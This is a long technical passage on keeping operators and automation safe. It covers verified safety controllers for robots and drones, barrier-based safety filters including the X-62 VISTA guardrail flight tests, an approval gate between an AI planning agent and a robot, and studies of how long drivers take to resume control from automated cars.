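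They built seven models by adding one hazard or accident at a time, with between 322 and about 22,000 states. A program then chose the controller's actions to suit different aims. For each choice they calculated the probability of getting from an unsafe state to a safe one without an accident:

| Aim | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest productivity, in the model with the most hazards and accidents | 72% on average, and 0% from the worst state |
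| Best use of the safety controller, in six of the seven models | 100% from every unsafe state |
| Best use of the safety controller, in the remaining model | 98% on average, and 95% from the worst state |

The 100% is calculated only from states in which the controller has already sensed the hazard, so it leaves out the cases that the range finder misses. The program also chose the actions of the operator and the machines, along with the controller's. As Gleirscher and Calinescu say, the result is safe relative to those choices, and they assume a trained operator who makes realistic errors but means no harm. Their proof covers several hazards, including some that depend on where people stand, but only for a cooperative operator, while the inspection robot's proof covers one narrow constraint for any operator.

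The controller also has to be translated into executable code. Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Verified synthesis of optimal safety controllers for human-robot collaboration*, then ran randomised tests in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the work cell. They reused the properties from model checking as tests, which is a sensible way to look for translation mistakes. They used the twin in place of the physical laboratory because pandemic restrictions kept them out of it at a critical stage.

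### Safe-ROS, from sentence to robot

Benjumea and colleagues took a single requirement, the 5 cm stopping rule, from written text to a moving robot. The robot runs on ROS, widely used software that passes messages between a robot's programs. A separate safety agent monitors the distance readings and can stop the robot whatever the navigation software commands.

They first entered the requirement in FRET, a tool that turns structured English into temporal logic. A FRET sentence has fields for the scope, condition, component, timing and response. FRET treats a blank timing field as "eventually", and Benjumea and colleagues verified this weaker requirement instead of "immediately". The difference matters at such a short range because a robot moving at 0.3 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² needs 4.5 cm to stop, and a message delay of 0.1 seconds adds another 3 cm, which is enough to cause a collision.

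The agent's only rule is to send the stop signal when it believes that an obstacle is too close, and then record that the robot has stopped. The model checker examined the agent's program directly, so no one had to build a separate model of the agent by hand. But the rule sets the belief "stopped" without checking the wheels, so the property would hold even if the brakes had failed.

It may also hold simply because the agent never faced an obstacle during the check. The published extract of the model-checking environment supplies the belief "stopped" at random but never supplies "too close", and the full version may not supply it either. Checking whether any run contains "too close" would settle the question.

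The next proof concerns the component between the navigation software and the wheels. Benjumea and colleagues modelled it by hand in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, which verified all three parts of the model automatically. The proof shows that the component outputs zero during a stop and passes commands through unchanged at other times. It doesn't show that every command goes through the component, because the model leaves out the message connections.

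The model has other gaps that matter for overrides:

- A stop message only sets a flag, and the zero command goes out when the next velocity command arrives. If the navigation software has just sent "forward" and then crashes, nothing in the model cancels that command.
- The component starts with no stop active. If it restarts while the robot is too close to a wall, it lets commands through until another stop message arrives.
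- According to the paper, normal driving resumes when stop messages cease. In the model, it resumes only when a message cancels the stop.

The actual component may handle the first two cases better than the model does, but the proof doesn't cover them.

Benjumea and colleagues then sent the robot round three inspection points and back to its start in a simulated waste store. The safety agent often stopped the robot, so they adjusted the navigation software to keep it away from unsafe areas, but the agent still had to intervene several times. They reasonably see this as a sign that the agent is necessary. The interventions also mean that the mission's safety repeatedly depended on parts that nobody had verified. The robot's perfect record in the laboratory covers only obstacles that it detected, so an obstacle that its sensor missed would not have counted as a failure.

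Safe-ROS verifies one stopping rule and the logic that gives it priority, but not the sensors, motors, ROS or operating system. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover perception errors or message delays. The safety agent also shares its distance sensor and computer with the navigation software it supervises, so one fault could disable both. The design allows for separate hardware, but Benjumea and colleagues have not built it yet.

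They also note that a hardware cut-off could do the agent's present job. For a single stopping rule, the cut-off would probably be better because it has fewer parts to trust. The agent is meant for rules that a cut-off can't carry out, such as driving back to a door. For those rules, the proof would have to cover where the robot goes as well as whether it stops.

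## How are unsafe commands stopped while the system runs?

The stopping rule in *Safe-ROS* either lets a command through or cancels it. This is too crude, because many dangerous commands would be harmless if they were shorter, slower or given a minute later. To handle them, the machine has to predict what a command will do. One way to organise this is to treat everything the operator says or does as a request.

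### Commands as requests

The drone in *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs*, published in July 2026, takes requests by voice, gesture or on-screen button. The operator first pairs with the drone, which turns to face them and records its position as an anchor. Directions follow the operator's point of view, so they don't have to work out which way a distant drone is pointing. For example, a drone facing them moves to its own left when told to "go right".

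Suppose the operator says "go right" when there is a cliff 3 m away on that side, and the drone must keep at least 2.5 m from terrain. The request goes through five stages:

1. Interpret: the software recognises the phrase and calculates how confident it is. Below a threshold, it drops the request.
2. Validate: it plans a sideways movement of 1 m, the most that one request allows, and predicts the clearance along the path. A full metre would leave only 2 m.
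3. Constrain: it shortens the movement along the same line until the path is safe, here to 0.5 m. If no length is safe, it rejects the request.
4. Execute: the drone flies the half metre within a speed limit.
5. Monitor: the software keeps checking the constraints during the flight. If it detects or predicts a breach, the drone breaks off and hovers.

Six guard conditions determine whether a movement may start. One concerns confidence in the request, and the other five apply to the predicted path: its clearance from terrain, its separation from other drones, its altitude, its length, and whether it stays inside the geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted area. The drone also rejects movements when its information about neighbouring drones is too old.

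A further limit keeps each movement inside a sphere around the anchor, with a radius of 5 m in the published example:

(x − x_A)² + (y − y_A)² + (z − z_A)² ≤ 5²

This limit would catch a fault that made a single movement overrun, but it doesn't keep the drone near its starting point, because the anchor moves with each new command. Ten requests of 1 m can take the drone 10 m from where it started without ever bringing it near the edge of a sphere. To limit the drone's distance from its starting point, the anchor would have to stay fixed.

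The stop command should be treated differently from other commands. The voice software gives a final result only after it detects silence, and it discards anything that doesn't match a known phrase. This works for movement commands such as "go right", because ignoring an unclear one does no harm. Ignoring an unclear "stop" may cause a crash, while an unnecessary stop delays the drone by a few seconds. The published model has no lower threshold for accepting "stop", although one would be justified for the same reasons that machinery law gives emergency stops special status.

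The researchers tested voice, gesture and button input in a laboratory with a simple simulated drone. When they put obstacles in its way, the drone halted or shortened its movement. They report no success rates, and the simulation had no wind, satellite-position drift or communication delay, so the tests give little evidence of how well the design works outdoors. Nobody has yet formally verified the design, although its requirements are clear and precise enough for that.

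### Requests that wait for approval

A request can be unacceptable even when the robot's path is clear. For example, a robot arm working among people might need a supervisor's consent before it grasps anything heavy. *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, an experiment from April 2026, puts an approval gate in a checking layer between the robot and the AI agent that plans its actions. The layer can allow a request, modify it, deny it or refer it to a person.

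The gate's perfect record in blocking unapproved requests, with simulated approvals, was close to certain in advance, because "no approval, no action" is a rule in the program. The test confirms that the rule is connected properly. Other results from the same simulated robot tell more about what such a layer can miss:

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised request, checked before execution | Blocked in 490 of 507 cases |
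| Legitimate request, checked before execution | Blocked in 0 of 493 cases |
| Violation after an action had begun | Detected in 61% of cases |
| Person coming too close during an action | Detected in 25% of cases |

The paper proves that no request can bypass the checks, assuming the layer is the only route to the motors. The 17 unauthorised requests that got through were checked, but the rules failed to catch them, for instance when the agent used a permitted skill in a setting where that skill was forbidden.

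The detection rates are weak evidence about real sensors, because the researchers chose them. They gave the monitor a 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% chance of noticing a violation, depending on the setting, for an average of 60%. The low figure for people also results from the researchers' choices. The monitor reacts to people only in the setting labelled as shared with humans, one of four, so that detector was off most of the time. This is still a design weakness, because the monitor does not protect a person who walks into an area labelled as empty.

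Like the inspection robot's queued arm movement, an approval can also be out of date by the time it takes effect. The simulated checks took less than a microsecond, but a supervisor may need ten seconds to answer, and someone can walk up to the arm in that time. The system should therefore repeat its checks after the approval arrives. If the checking layer crashes, the robot halts, which is right only where halting is safe.

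### Why the present margin is not enough

Every check described so far needs a way to tell whether a command is safe, and the machine's present state is not enough to determine this. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies the safety constraint because it has not hit the wall, but it will in about 14 milliseconds, and no command can prevent that.

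Engineers therefore work with a smaller set of states, the safe set. A state belongs to it if the backup controller, taking over at that moment, could keep the machine within the constraint from then on. For a car whose backup is to brake, the distance d to the wall must be at least the stopping distance. The safety margin h is what remains:

h = d − v²/2b

Here v is the speed and b is the braking deceleration. A car 60 m from the wall, travelling at 20 m/s and able to brake at 4 m/s², needs 50 m to stop, so h is 10 m. The safe set contains every state in which h is zero or more.

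Most machines have no such neat formula. The filter can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the present state, over and over while the machine runs, and take the smallest margin it finds:

h(x) = min { smallest c(φ(θ, x)) for 0 ≤ θ ≤ T, r(φ(T, x)) }

φ(θ, x) is the state that the machine would reach after θ seconds of the backup manoeuvre, starting from state x. The function c measures how far that state is from breaching the constraint. The function r is zero or more if the manoeuvre has brought the machine, after T seconds, to a condition that it can maintain indefinitely, such as standing still.

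The term with r is easy to leave out, but without it the filter can miss a collision. Suppose the car is 45 m from the wall and the filter predicts only three seconds of braking. At the end of the prediction the car is 3 m from the wall, so the constraint holds throughout. But the car is still moving at 8 m/s and needs another 8 m to stop.

Simulating one manoeuvre takes far less computation than finding every state from which some rescue is possible, which soon becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. However, it also makes the filter more cautious. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the size and shape of the safe set depend on the backup controller. If the backup can only brake, the filter will stop a car that could have steered round the obstacle.

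### Switching at the edge, or slowing down before it

The simplest safety filter is a switch. Before each step, it predicts the state the operator's command would lead to. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over. Automatic ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft works this way.

The proof is an induction like the one for the robot's gate. The machine starts in the safe set, and both accepted commands and the backup keep it there. As with the gate, the proof holds no matter who gives the commands, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers don't need to repeat it when they replace, say, one AI controller with another.

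However, a switch is abrupt. Suppose the filter checks the car with the 10 m margin every tenth of a second while the driver holds a steady speed. The margin shrinks by 2 m per step, so after half a second the car goes from no braking to full braking. If the brakes then work slightly better than the filter predicted, the margin grows again, control returns to the driver, and the car can alternate between no braking and full braking.

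The control-barrier condition avoids this by limiting how quickly the margin may shrink:

h(next step) ≥ (1 − α) × h(now)

With h at 10 m and α = 0.2, the margin may shrink by 2 m in the next step. After that it may shrink by 1.6 m, then by 1.28 m, and so on, so it never reaches zero. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the operator asked for. For the driver who holds a steady speed, it works out like this:

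| Time | Margin h | Largest permitted reduction | Braking added by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m | 2 m | None |
| 0.1 s | 8 m | 1.6 m | 0.8 m/s² |
| 0.2 s | 6.4 m | 1.3 m | 1.4 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 3.3 m | 0.7 m | 2.6 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 1.1 m | 0.2 m | 3.5 m/s² |

The filter starts to act 0.4 s earlier than the switch would, and more gently. A driver who is already braking hard enough doesn't notice it. Accelerating at 2 m/s² at the start would use up about 3 m of margin in a single step, so the filter holds the car at a steady speed if the driver tries to. A smaller α makes the filter act sooner and more gradually, while α = 1 lets the operator use the whole margin in one step.

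The condition works only if h accounts for the stopping distance. If h were the distance to the wall alone, the condition at 60 m would let that distance shrink by 12 m per step, and the car covers only 2 m. The filter would do nothing until the car was 10 m from the wall, which is 40 m too late. By then, even full braking would not satisfy the condition. When h accounts for the stopping distance, full braking is always permitted, because the stopping distance then shrinks exactly as fast as the distance to the wall and h stays the same.

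### Blending the pilot with a backup

To find the closest permitted command, a barrier filter has to know how each possible command would change h. When h comes from simulating a whole manoeuvre, this calculation becomes heavy for a machine with many state variables, such as an aircraft. The filter in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, called Guardrails, avoids the calculation by mixing the pilot's command with the backup's:

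command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = exp(−β max(0, h))

The margin h is again the smallest one along the predicted backup manoeuvre. The constant β sets how close to the limit the backup begins to matter. Suppose that β is 1, the pilot requests a load factor of 4 g, meaning a force of four times their weight, and the backup requests 1 g:

| Margin h | λ | Resulting command |
|---|---|---|
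| 3 | 0.05 | 3.85 g |
| 1 | 0.37 | 2.9 g |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.3 g |
| 0 | 1 | 1 g |

The pilot's share of the blended command shrinks as the aircraft nears the edge of the safe set and reaches zero at the edge. Only the backup's command remains there, and by definition it keeps the aircraft in the set. The ferry's blend depended instead on how long the operator had held the joystick, so it could not keep the vessel away from a buoy.

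The formula's drawback is that, unlike a barrier filter, it doesn't account for whether the pilot's command is dangerous. If the limit in the example is a minimum altitude, a pilot might correctly pull up at 4 g, but at h = 1 the formula would still reduce the pull to 2.9 g, whereas a barrier filter would leave it unchanged. The pilot regains control as the aircraft climbs and the margin grows.

### The flights of September 2024

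Between 9 and 20 September 2024, a human pilot flew 14 test points over five flights to test guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 on which software can take over the controls. The US Air Force Test Pilot School in California took part in the tests. A paper reporting the results in March 2026 describes the flights as the first use of a barrier-based controller on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft, as far as its authors know.

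A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so the backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. (In earlier tests with a quadrotor, the backup manoeuvre was to brake, which stopped the drone short of a virtual wall from over 100 km/h.) The radius of the turn is v²/(g tan φ), where v is the speed, φ is the bank angle and g is gravitational acceleration. At 200 m/s, a bank of 60 degrees gives a radius of about 2.4 km and a load factor of 2 g. At 75 degrees, the radius falls to 1.1 km, but the load factor rises to almost 3.9 g. A filter that allows steeper turns can let the pilot fly closer to the boundary before it acts, but the turn then puts a higher load on the pilot and aircraft.

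The team set limits in empty airspace and had the pilot try to break them:

| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor from 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The filter's command stayed within the limits, but the measured load factor exceeded them by fractions of a g |
| Altitude from 18,700 to 22,700 ft | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | The aircraft stayed between them |
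| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then rolled towards it for about 25 s | The aircraft turned to fly alongside it and stayed outside the closed airspace |
| Geofence, altitude floor and load factor together | Tried repeatedly over ten minutes to break them | The geofence and the floor held, with small load-factor overshoots |

For tests with several limits, the filter uses the smallest margin among them. This works because a single manoeuvre, the level turn, respects both the geofence and the altitude limits. Separate filters for each limit could have commanded incompatible manoeuvres.

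*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports a 100% success rate, but the load factor exceeded its limits by a fraction of a g. For load factor, Guardrails only capped the command at 4 g and did no blending. That is enough in the model, where the load factor approaches the commanded value smoothly and never passes it. The real aircraft overshot, which did no harm here but shows that a guarantee that holds in the model can fail in flight. A slightly lower cap or a more accurate model of the controls could prevent the overshoot.

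The model also treats the aircraft as a point, with eight state variables, such as altitude, roll angle and heading, and two commands, roll rate and load factor. It leaves out wind and changes in airspeed. During some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. No constraint covered speed, so the filter could enforce the altitude and boundary limits while this hazard developed. The team suggests adding limits on pitch and on the wing's angle to the airflow.

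Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as the pilot steered towards them and the backup steered away. Guardrails also acted earlier than necessary near the floor. A stronger response close to the limits would reduce the bouncing but give the pilot less control, so the team chose not to strengthen it. In the test of altitude limits alone, λ never reached 1, so the pilot always had some influence.

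The flights are the best evidence available that such a filter works against an operator who is trying to defeat it, because deliberate attempts test it much harder than normal flying would. But fourteen successes is a small number: if the tests were independent, a filter that failed 19% of such tests would still have a 5% chance of passing all fourteen. The lead author also runs a company that develops these filters, so tests by an outside team would be valuable.

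The pilot could also disengage Guardrails, and did so to end one test. The guarantee covers any stick input from the pilot, but not the command that turns the filter off.

### Keeping a task achievable

An operator can make a robot's task impossible without breaching a limit on position or force. Suppose the inspection robot must keep returning to its charger, and the operator drives it down a ramp that it cannot climb. The robot has hit nothing and is in a harmless location, but it can no longer get back to the charger.

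Guo, Andersson and Dimarogonas (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks*, designed a controller that prevents this. They write the robot's task in temporal logic and divide it into hard constraints, which must always hold, and soft ones, which the robot may break if necessary. A program builds a graph whose states combine the robot's location with its progress through the task, then searches for states from which the robot can no longer meet the hard constraints. The controller treats the corresponding places, including the bottom of the ramp, as forbidden, just as it treats walls.

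The robot's velocity is the sum of two commands:

u = u_r + κ u_h

The automation's command u_r always has full weight, while the weight κ of the operator's command u_h depends on the distance to the nearest forbidden place. Suppose the safety distance is 0.5 m and the buffer beyond it is 1 m. Then κ is 1 (full weight) at 1.5 m or more, 0.5 at 1 m, about 0.07 at 0.75 m, and 0 at 0.5 m or less. At the edge of a forbidden place, only the automation's command remains, however hard the operator pushes the joystick, and that command points away from the forbidden place.

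The proof therefore depends on the automation always steering the robot away from forbidden areas when it reaches their edge. It also assumes that the robot moves at exactly the commanded velocity and has no momentum, so it can stop instantly and distance alone is an adequate margin. A heavy robot might coast through the buffer, so its controller would need to account for stopping distance, as in the car example.

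Guo and colleagues tested the guarantee in a simulated 100 by 45 m office. The operator tried for 100 seconds to drive the robot into a room that a hard constraint forbade. The weight κ fell towards zero and the robot stayed out. They also ran a real robot, but its task had no forbidden room, so that run did not test the guarantee.

The soft constraints behave differently. Earlier in the simulation, the operator drove the robot through a corridor that it was supposed to avoid where possible. The program treated this as evidence of the operator's preference, cut the soft constraint's weight from 30 to about 16, and changed its plan. This is convenient for choosing routes, but a single override can make the robot more likely to break the same rule later, so anything that matters for safety should be a hard constraint.

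### What the guarantee depends on

A filter's proof covers every command that the operator can give, but it holds only while the filter's picture of the machine is right. Take the car that is 60 m from a wall at 20 m/s, where the filter calculates a margin of 10 m. Suppose that it is wrong in three ordinary ways:

| What the filter assumes | What is true | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes give 4 m/s² | A wet road allows only 3 m/s² | −16.7 m |
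| The brakes respond at once | They respond after 0.3 s | −6 m |
| The wall is 60 m away | The sensor reads 2 m too far | −2 m |

The real margin is about −15 m, so the car will hit the wall even if the driver brakes immediately. But the filter would let the driver continue at a steady speed.

The usual remedy is to plan for the worst case, with the weakest likely braking b_min, the longest delay δ and the largest sensor error e:

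h = d − v²/(2b_min) − vδ − e

A filter that uses this formula with the figures in the table would have started braking long before the car was 60 m from the wall. On a dry road with good sensors, the driver would find the filter overcautious. Designers have to choose the worst case to plan for, and the proof does not cover conditions worse than that.

The calculation needs to include the limits of the machine's actuators, such as brakes and motors, from the beginning. If a barrier filter calculates that the car must brake at 6 m/s² but the brakes can deliver only 4 m/s², the car brakes at 4 m/s² and breaches the constraint. The simulated backup manoeuvre avoids this error as long as it uses only forces that the machine can produce.

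The guarantee also holds only if the machine starts in the safe set. A pedestrian who steps out 20 m ahead can immediately put the car outside that set, without any command from the driver. The filter can then only limit the damage. To rule this out, the designer has to make assumptions about how other people and vehicles move, and slow the car wherever somebody might step out.

Finally, the backup has to end somewhere safe. The fighter's turn leaves it flying directly away from the geofence, which is safe only if there isn't another boundary ahead. In a closed area, the manoeuvre would have to end with the fighter circling. The inspection robot's backup has to drive it clear of the shield doorway before braking. This is harder to trust than braking alone because it depends on locating the doorway correctly.

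## How do people cope when control changes hands?

A safety filter can stop a driver from hitting a wall, but it can't steer a car through roadworks that the automation can't handle. The driver has to do that, perhaps after an hour of doing nothing. The car in the handover example could wait 11.4 seconds for its driver to take over. Experiments give an idea of how often that would be long enough and how well people drive afterwards.

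### Why watching a machine is poor preparation

Designers automate the tasks they can, then leave the operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed to do either. After about half an hour, even a motivated person can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Manual skill also fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be rusty when the automation fails, which is when the job needs the most skill. Bainbridge also argued that the most reliable automation may require the most operator training, because its operators rarely get to practise.

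*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) describes an experiment in which participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends or makes choices, until the program failed. The experiment measured situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around you, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and how much control they had kept beforehand strongly affected their awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought participants lost awareness mainly because their work changed from active to passive. If so, giving operators a share of the decisions will help them more than telling them to pay attention.

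Monitoring is also tiring. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers in conditionally automated cars, which let the driver look away from the road until the car issues a takeover request. They distinguish drowsiness, a strong inclination to sleep, from fatigue, which monotony can cause in someone who isn't sleepy. Both make a driver less able to work out what is going on.

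People can trust automation too much or too little. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes both in a simulator study. While the car drove itself, some participants lay across the seat or rested their head on an arm against the window. Others kept glancing up from their magazines at the road, although nobody had asked them to. The second group gave up some of the benefit of automation but probably had a better idea of the traffic when they were asked to take over.

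### How long a takeover takes

A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues was for years the standard reference on takeover times. According to Liang and colleagues, it covered 520 takeover cases, whose mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

The newer review finds no single time that would suit every situation. It gives results from individual experiments that show what moves the mean:

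| What changed | Mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Traffic, from light to heavy (young drivers with no other task) | 2.58 s to 3.52 s |
| Age, from younger to older (drivers who were reading) | 3.61 s to 4.33 s |
| Alert, from visual only to visual with vibration (drivers watching a video) | 2.42 s to 1.88 s |
| Time budget, from 3 s to 15 s | 2.07 s to 3.08 s |

The age effect is uncertain, because another experiment in the review found no significant difference between young and old drivers. In each of the first three rows, the standard deviation within a group is also at least as large as the difference between the groups. Age and traffic density are therefore weak predictors of how fast a particular driver will be.

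Takeover times are also skewed. Most drivers respond within a few seconds, but a minority take far longer, so a time budget based on the mean is too short for them.

The Department for Transport study shows how long this tail can be. Its researchers analysed data from 87 drivers, 63 at University College London (UCL) and 24 at Loughborough University. Each driver made eight automated trips of two to four minutes. During six of the trips, they did something else, such as watching a film, playing Tetris on a phone, doing a puzzle or "eating" cotton balls in place of popcorn. Every trip ended with a takeover request, either for roadworks ahead or because a traffic jam had cleared. The drivers had 30 seconds to respond and were told to take over "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so".

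The mean takeover time was between 3 and 5.5 seconds for every activity, shortest when drivers had nothing else to do and longest when they were playing Tetris. Individual times ranged from 0.70 to 24.40 seconds. At 68 mph, the speed in the roadworks trips, a car covers about 740 m in 24.40 seconds.

At a rough estimate from published figures, about 6% of takeovers by people playing Tetris would miss UN Regulation 157's ten-second mark. In the UCL study, these takeovers took a mean of 4.58 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3.18 seconds. The estimate assumes that the times follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for skewed data. With those values, the curve has a median of about 3.8 seconds, close to the measured 3.74 seconds. After ten seconds, a car that follows the regulation may start its minimal-risk manoeuvre, so the likely result is a stationary car in a motorway lane rather than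 an immediate crash. If many thousands of cars issued such requests every day, a 6% miss rate could leave many of them stopped in traffic lanes.

Drivers who are in no hurry can need even longer to take over. *Learning From Drivers* cites experiments in which they took from about 2 to more than 40 seconds, depending on the scenario and the driver's state.

Reported takeover times on real roads are shorter. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported, with an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half of Zhang's figure. They attribute the gap to the difference between real cars and simulators. The drivers may explain as much of it, because manufacturers' test drivers are usually paid to watch the road, while an owner may be watching a film.

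### Touching the wheel and driving well

Some researchers measure takeover time until the driver's hands return to the wheel. Others measure it until the first deliberate input, usually defined as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues prefer the second definition. They point to two experiments in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed between scenarios, probably because grabbing the wheel is close to a reflex. A driver who grabs the wheel within a second may not yet know why they need to take over.

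Even a deliberate input doesn't show that the driver is in good control. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reports that drivers may swerve, overshoot and be less aware for a few seconds after a takeover. One experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues varied how much time remained after drivers had taken over. Of the four values tested, from three to six seconds, four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions down to the rate the experimenters had set. By that measure, a driver who makes a first input after three seconds needs at least seven seconds in total.

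The Department for Transport study also recorded whether drivers had stopped what they were doing. To count as fully disengaged, drivers had to end the activity completely and put away whatever they were using.

| Activity | Fully disengaged, UCL | Fully disengaged, Loughborough |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris on a handheld phone | 12.1% | 82.6% |
| Film on a phone in a cradle | 15.5% | 43.5% |
| Puzzle | 79.7% | 83.3% |
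| Cotton-ball popcorn | 81.4% | 79.2% |
| Drinking water | 88.1% | 87.5% |
| Magazine | Over 90% | Over 90% |

At UCL, most people with a phone therefore started driving while the film or game was still running. Many couldn't turn the game off, and its music kept playing after they had put the phone down. Some drivers looked back at the phone or tried again to stop the game while driving.

The handover procedure may explain the striking gap between the two sites. Drivers at UCL got control as soon as they moved the wheel or a pedal, while drivers at Loughborough had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher transferred control. Saying the words may have prompted people to put the phone away first, which would support the confirmation steps in the handover protocol. But the sites barely differed for the other four activities, and the Loughborough group was small. The two teams may instead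 have judged a paused or abandoned game differently. An experiment that used both procedures at one site could settle the question cheaply.

After taking control, the drivers rarely checked their mirrors. They looked mainly at the road ahead and the speedometer, and some looked at the car's display. A person can steer safely within a lane this way for a while, but can't safely change lanes without checking the mirrors.

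Putting things away also adds to the time drivers need to take over. At UCL, some drivers put the cap back on their pen before they took the wheel. A model of reaction time that covers only the steps from the driver's brain to their hands would leave out this delay.

### Seventeen hockey players

Some drivers may be slow for reasons that neither they nor the car can detect. Binghamton University's *History of head injury could affect your ability to use self-driving vehicles* (2026) describes an experiment published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Researchers compared ice hockey players who had a history of concussion or repeated blows to the head with people of about the same age who didn't play high-contact sports. Thompson's *Self-Driving Cars Might Not Be Safe For Everyone, Study Says* (2026) reports that each group had 17 people. The Austrian newspaper Krone describes the players as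 professionals.

Each person spent an hour in a driving simulator. The players took over successfully in 81% of cases and the comparison group in 93%. The players were also slower to take control, kept it for less time, and were worse at answering questions about what would happen in the next few seconds. Yet they did no worse on cognitive tests and didn't report more mental strain. If that pattern is real, neither a standard cognitive test nor the driver's own impression would show that the driver was less able to take over.

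With only 17 people in each group, the study can't show that the gap of 12 percentage points is real. The university's account does not give the number of takeovers each person attempted or define success. If every takeover were independent, each group would need about 60 of them, or only three or four per person, for a gap this large to be statistically significant by the usual test. But takeovers by the same person are not independent, and a few poor performers could produce the whole gap. For example, if 14 of the players succeeded 93% of the time, like the comparison group, and the other three succeeded 25% of the time, the players' average would be 81%.

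Hockey players may also differ from other people in sleep, driving experience or willingness to take risks, so the design can't isolate the effect of head injuries. Krone reports that the researchers want further studies. The result justifies a larger experiment, preferably one that compares players with and without a history of concussion, but it doesn't justify keeping anyone from using an automated car. The healthy comparison group failed in 7% of takeovers, and those failures probably deserve as much attention, since most drivers resemble that group more closely.

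### When the machine changes the command

A safety filter creates a smaller handover, which may last less than a second. The operator turns the wheel one way, and the machine does something slightly different. The F-16 test flights showed that such a filter can keep an aircraft within limits, but the pilot was a professional who was deliberately provoking it.

*Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) tested two filters on ordinary people in a realistic racing game. The 83 participants drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes under one of three conditions, and another five minutes without help. In the middle session, 29 people had a filter that took over completely at the last moment, like the switch described earlier. Another 29 had a smooth filter, which used a barrier condition to make the smallest change that kept the car safe. The remaining 25 had no filter. The researchers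 told all participants that they might receive help from an AI, so that believing they had help would affect every group alike.

Both filters used the same neural network to estimate the safety margin, so they differed only in how they intervened. Whenever a filter changed a command, arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of the change. After each session, participants rated statements such as "I felt I was in control of the vehicle throughout the race" on a five-point scale.

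| Outcome | Smooth filter compared with none | Smooth filter compared with last-moment filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Less often | No significant difference |
| Collisions | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Sense of control | No significant difference | Stronger |
| Comfort (smoothness of the drive) | No significant difference | Better |
| Satisfaction | Higher | Higher |

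The smooth filter intervened 30.3% of the time, against 19.7% for the last-moment filter, but its changes were smaller on average. Drivers seem to mind a large, sudden correction more than frequent slight ones. With the last-moment filter, they felt less in control than they had in the first session, and they found its actions significantly less predictable than those of an assistant that, unknown to them, did nothing.

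These ratings matter for safety because people turn off systems they dislike. Oh and colleagues mention drivers who disable lane-keeping systems that bounce the car between the lane markings, even though the systems reduce lane departures. A slightly less effective filter is therefore safer if people leave it on but would switch off the better one.

The study is strong evidence that the way a filter intervenes matters, because two filters with the same safety estimate left people with very different impressions. The evidence that the smooth filter does not reduce drivers' sense of control is weaker. Drivers using it did not score significantly differently from those driving without a filter, but the unassisted group had the highest average score. With groups of 29 and 25, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least three quarters of a standard deviation,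 so the study could easily have missed a moderate reduction in drivers' sense of control.

The collision result has a more specific explanation, which is that Oh and colleagues didn't train the filter to treat the other car as a hostile opponent. A filter trained that way would never let anyone overtake. They accept that their filter can't guarantee to prevent every collision. The safety margin is also a neural network's estimate, so the low accident rate is an experimental result and doesn't prove that the filter is safe for every possible command.

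### Remedies

#### Earlier warnings

The simplest remedy is to ask sooner. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues review, drivers had between 3 and 15 seconds:

| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left over |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

People used a little of the extra time before taking over, which left the rest for understanding the traffic and choosing what to do. The benefit of extra time has a limit, though. Another experiment tested time budgets of up to 60 seconds and found 10 seconds acceptable. Drivers may mistake a request that comes far too early for a false alarm and ignore it. Preferences also differ, and older people in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15.

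Liang and colleagues calculate from a set of such experiments that the recommended budget exceeds the mean takeover time by six seconds on average. This figure should be treated as a minimum, because in eight of the eleven experiments in their table, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tried. Those eight experiments show that more time was better within the range tested, but they can't show where the benefit stops.

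An earlier request is no remedy for events that the car can't foresee, such as a lorry shedding its load.

#### Driver monitoring

Instead of a fixed budget, Liang and colleagues propose one that adapts to the driver. The car would predict how long this driver needs at this moment and add a buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

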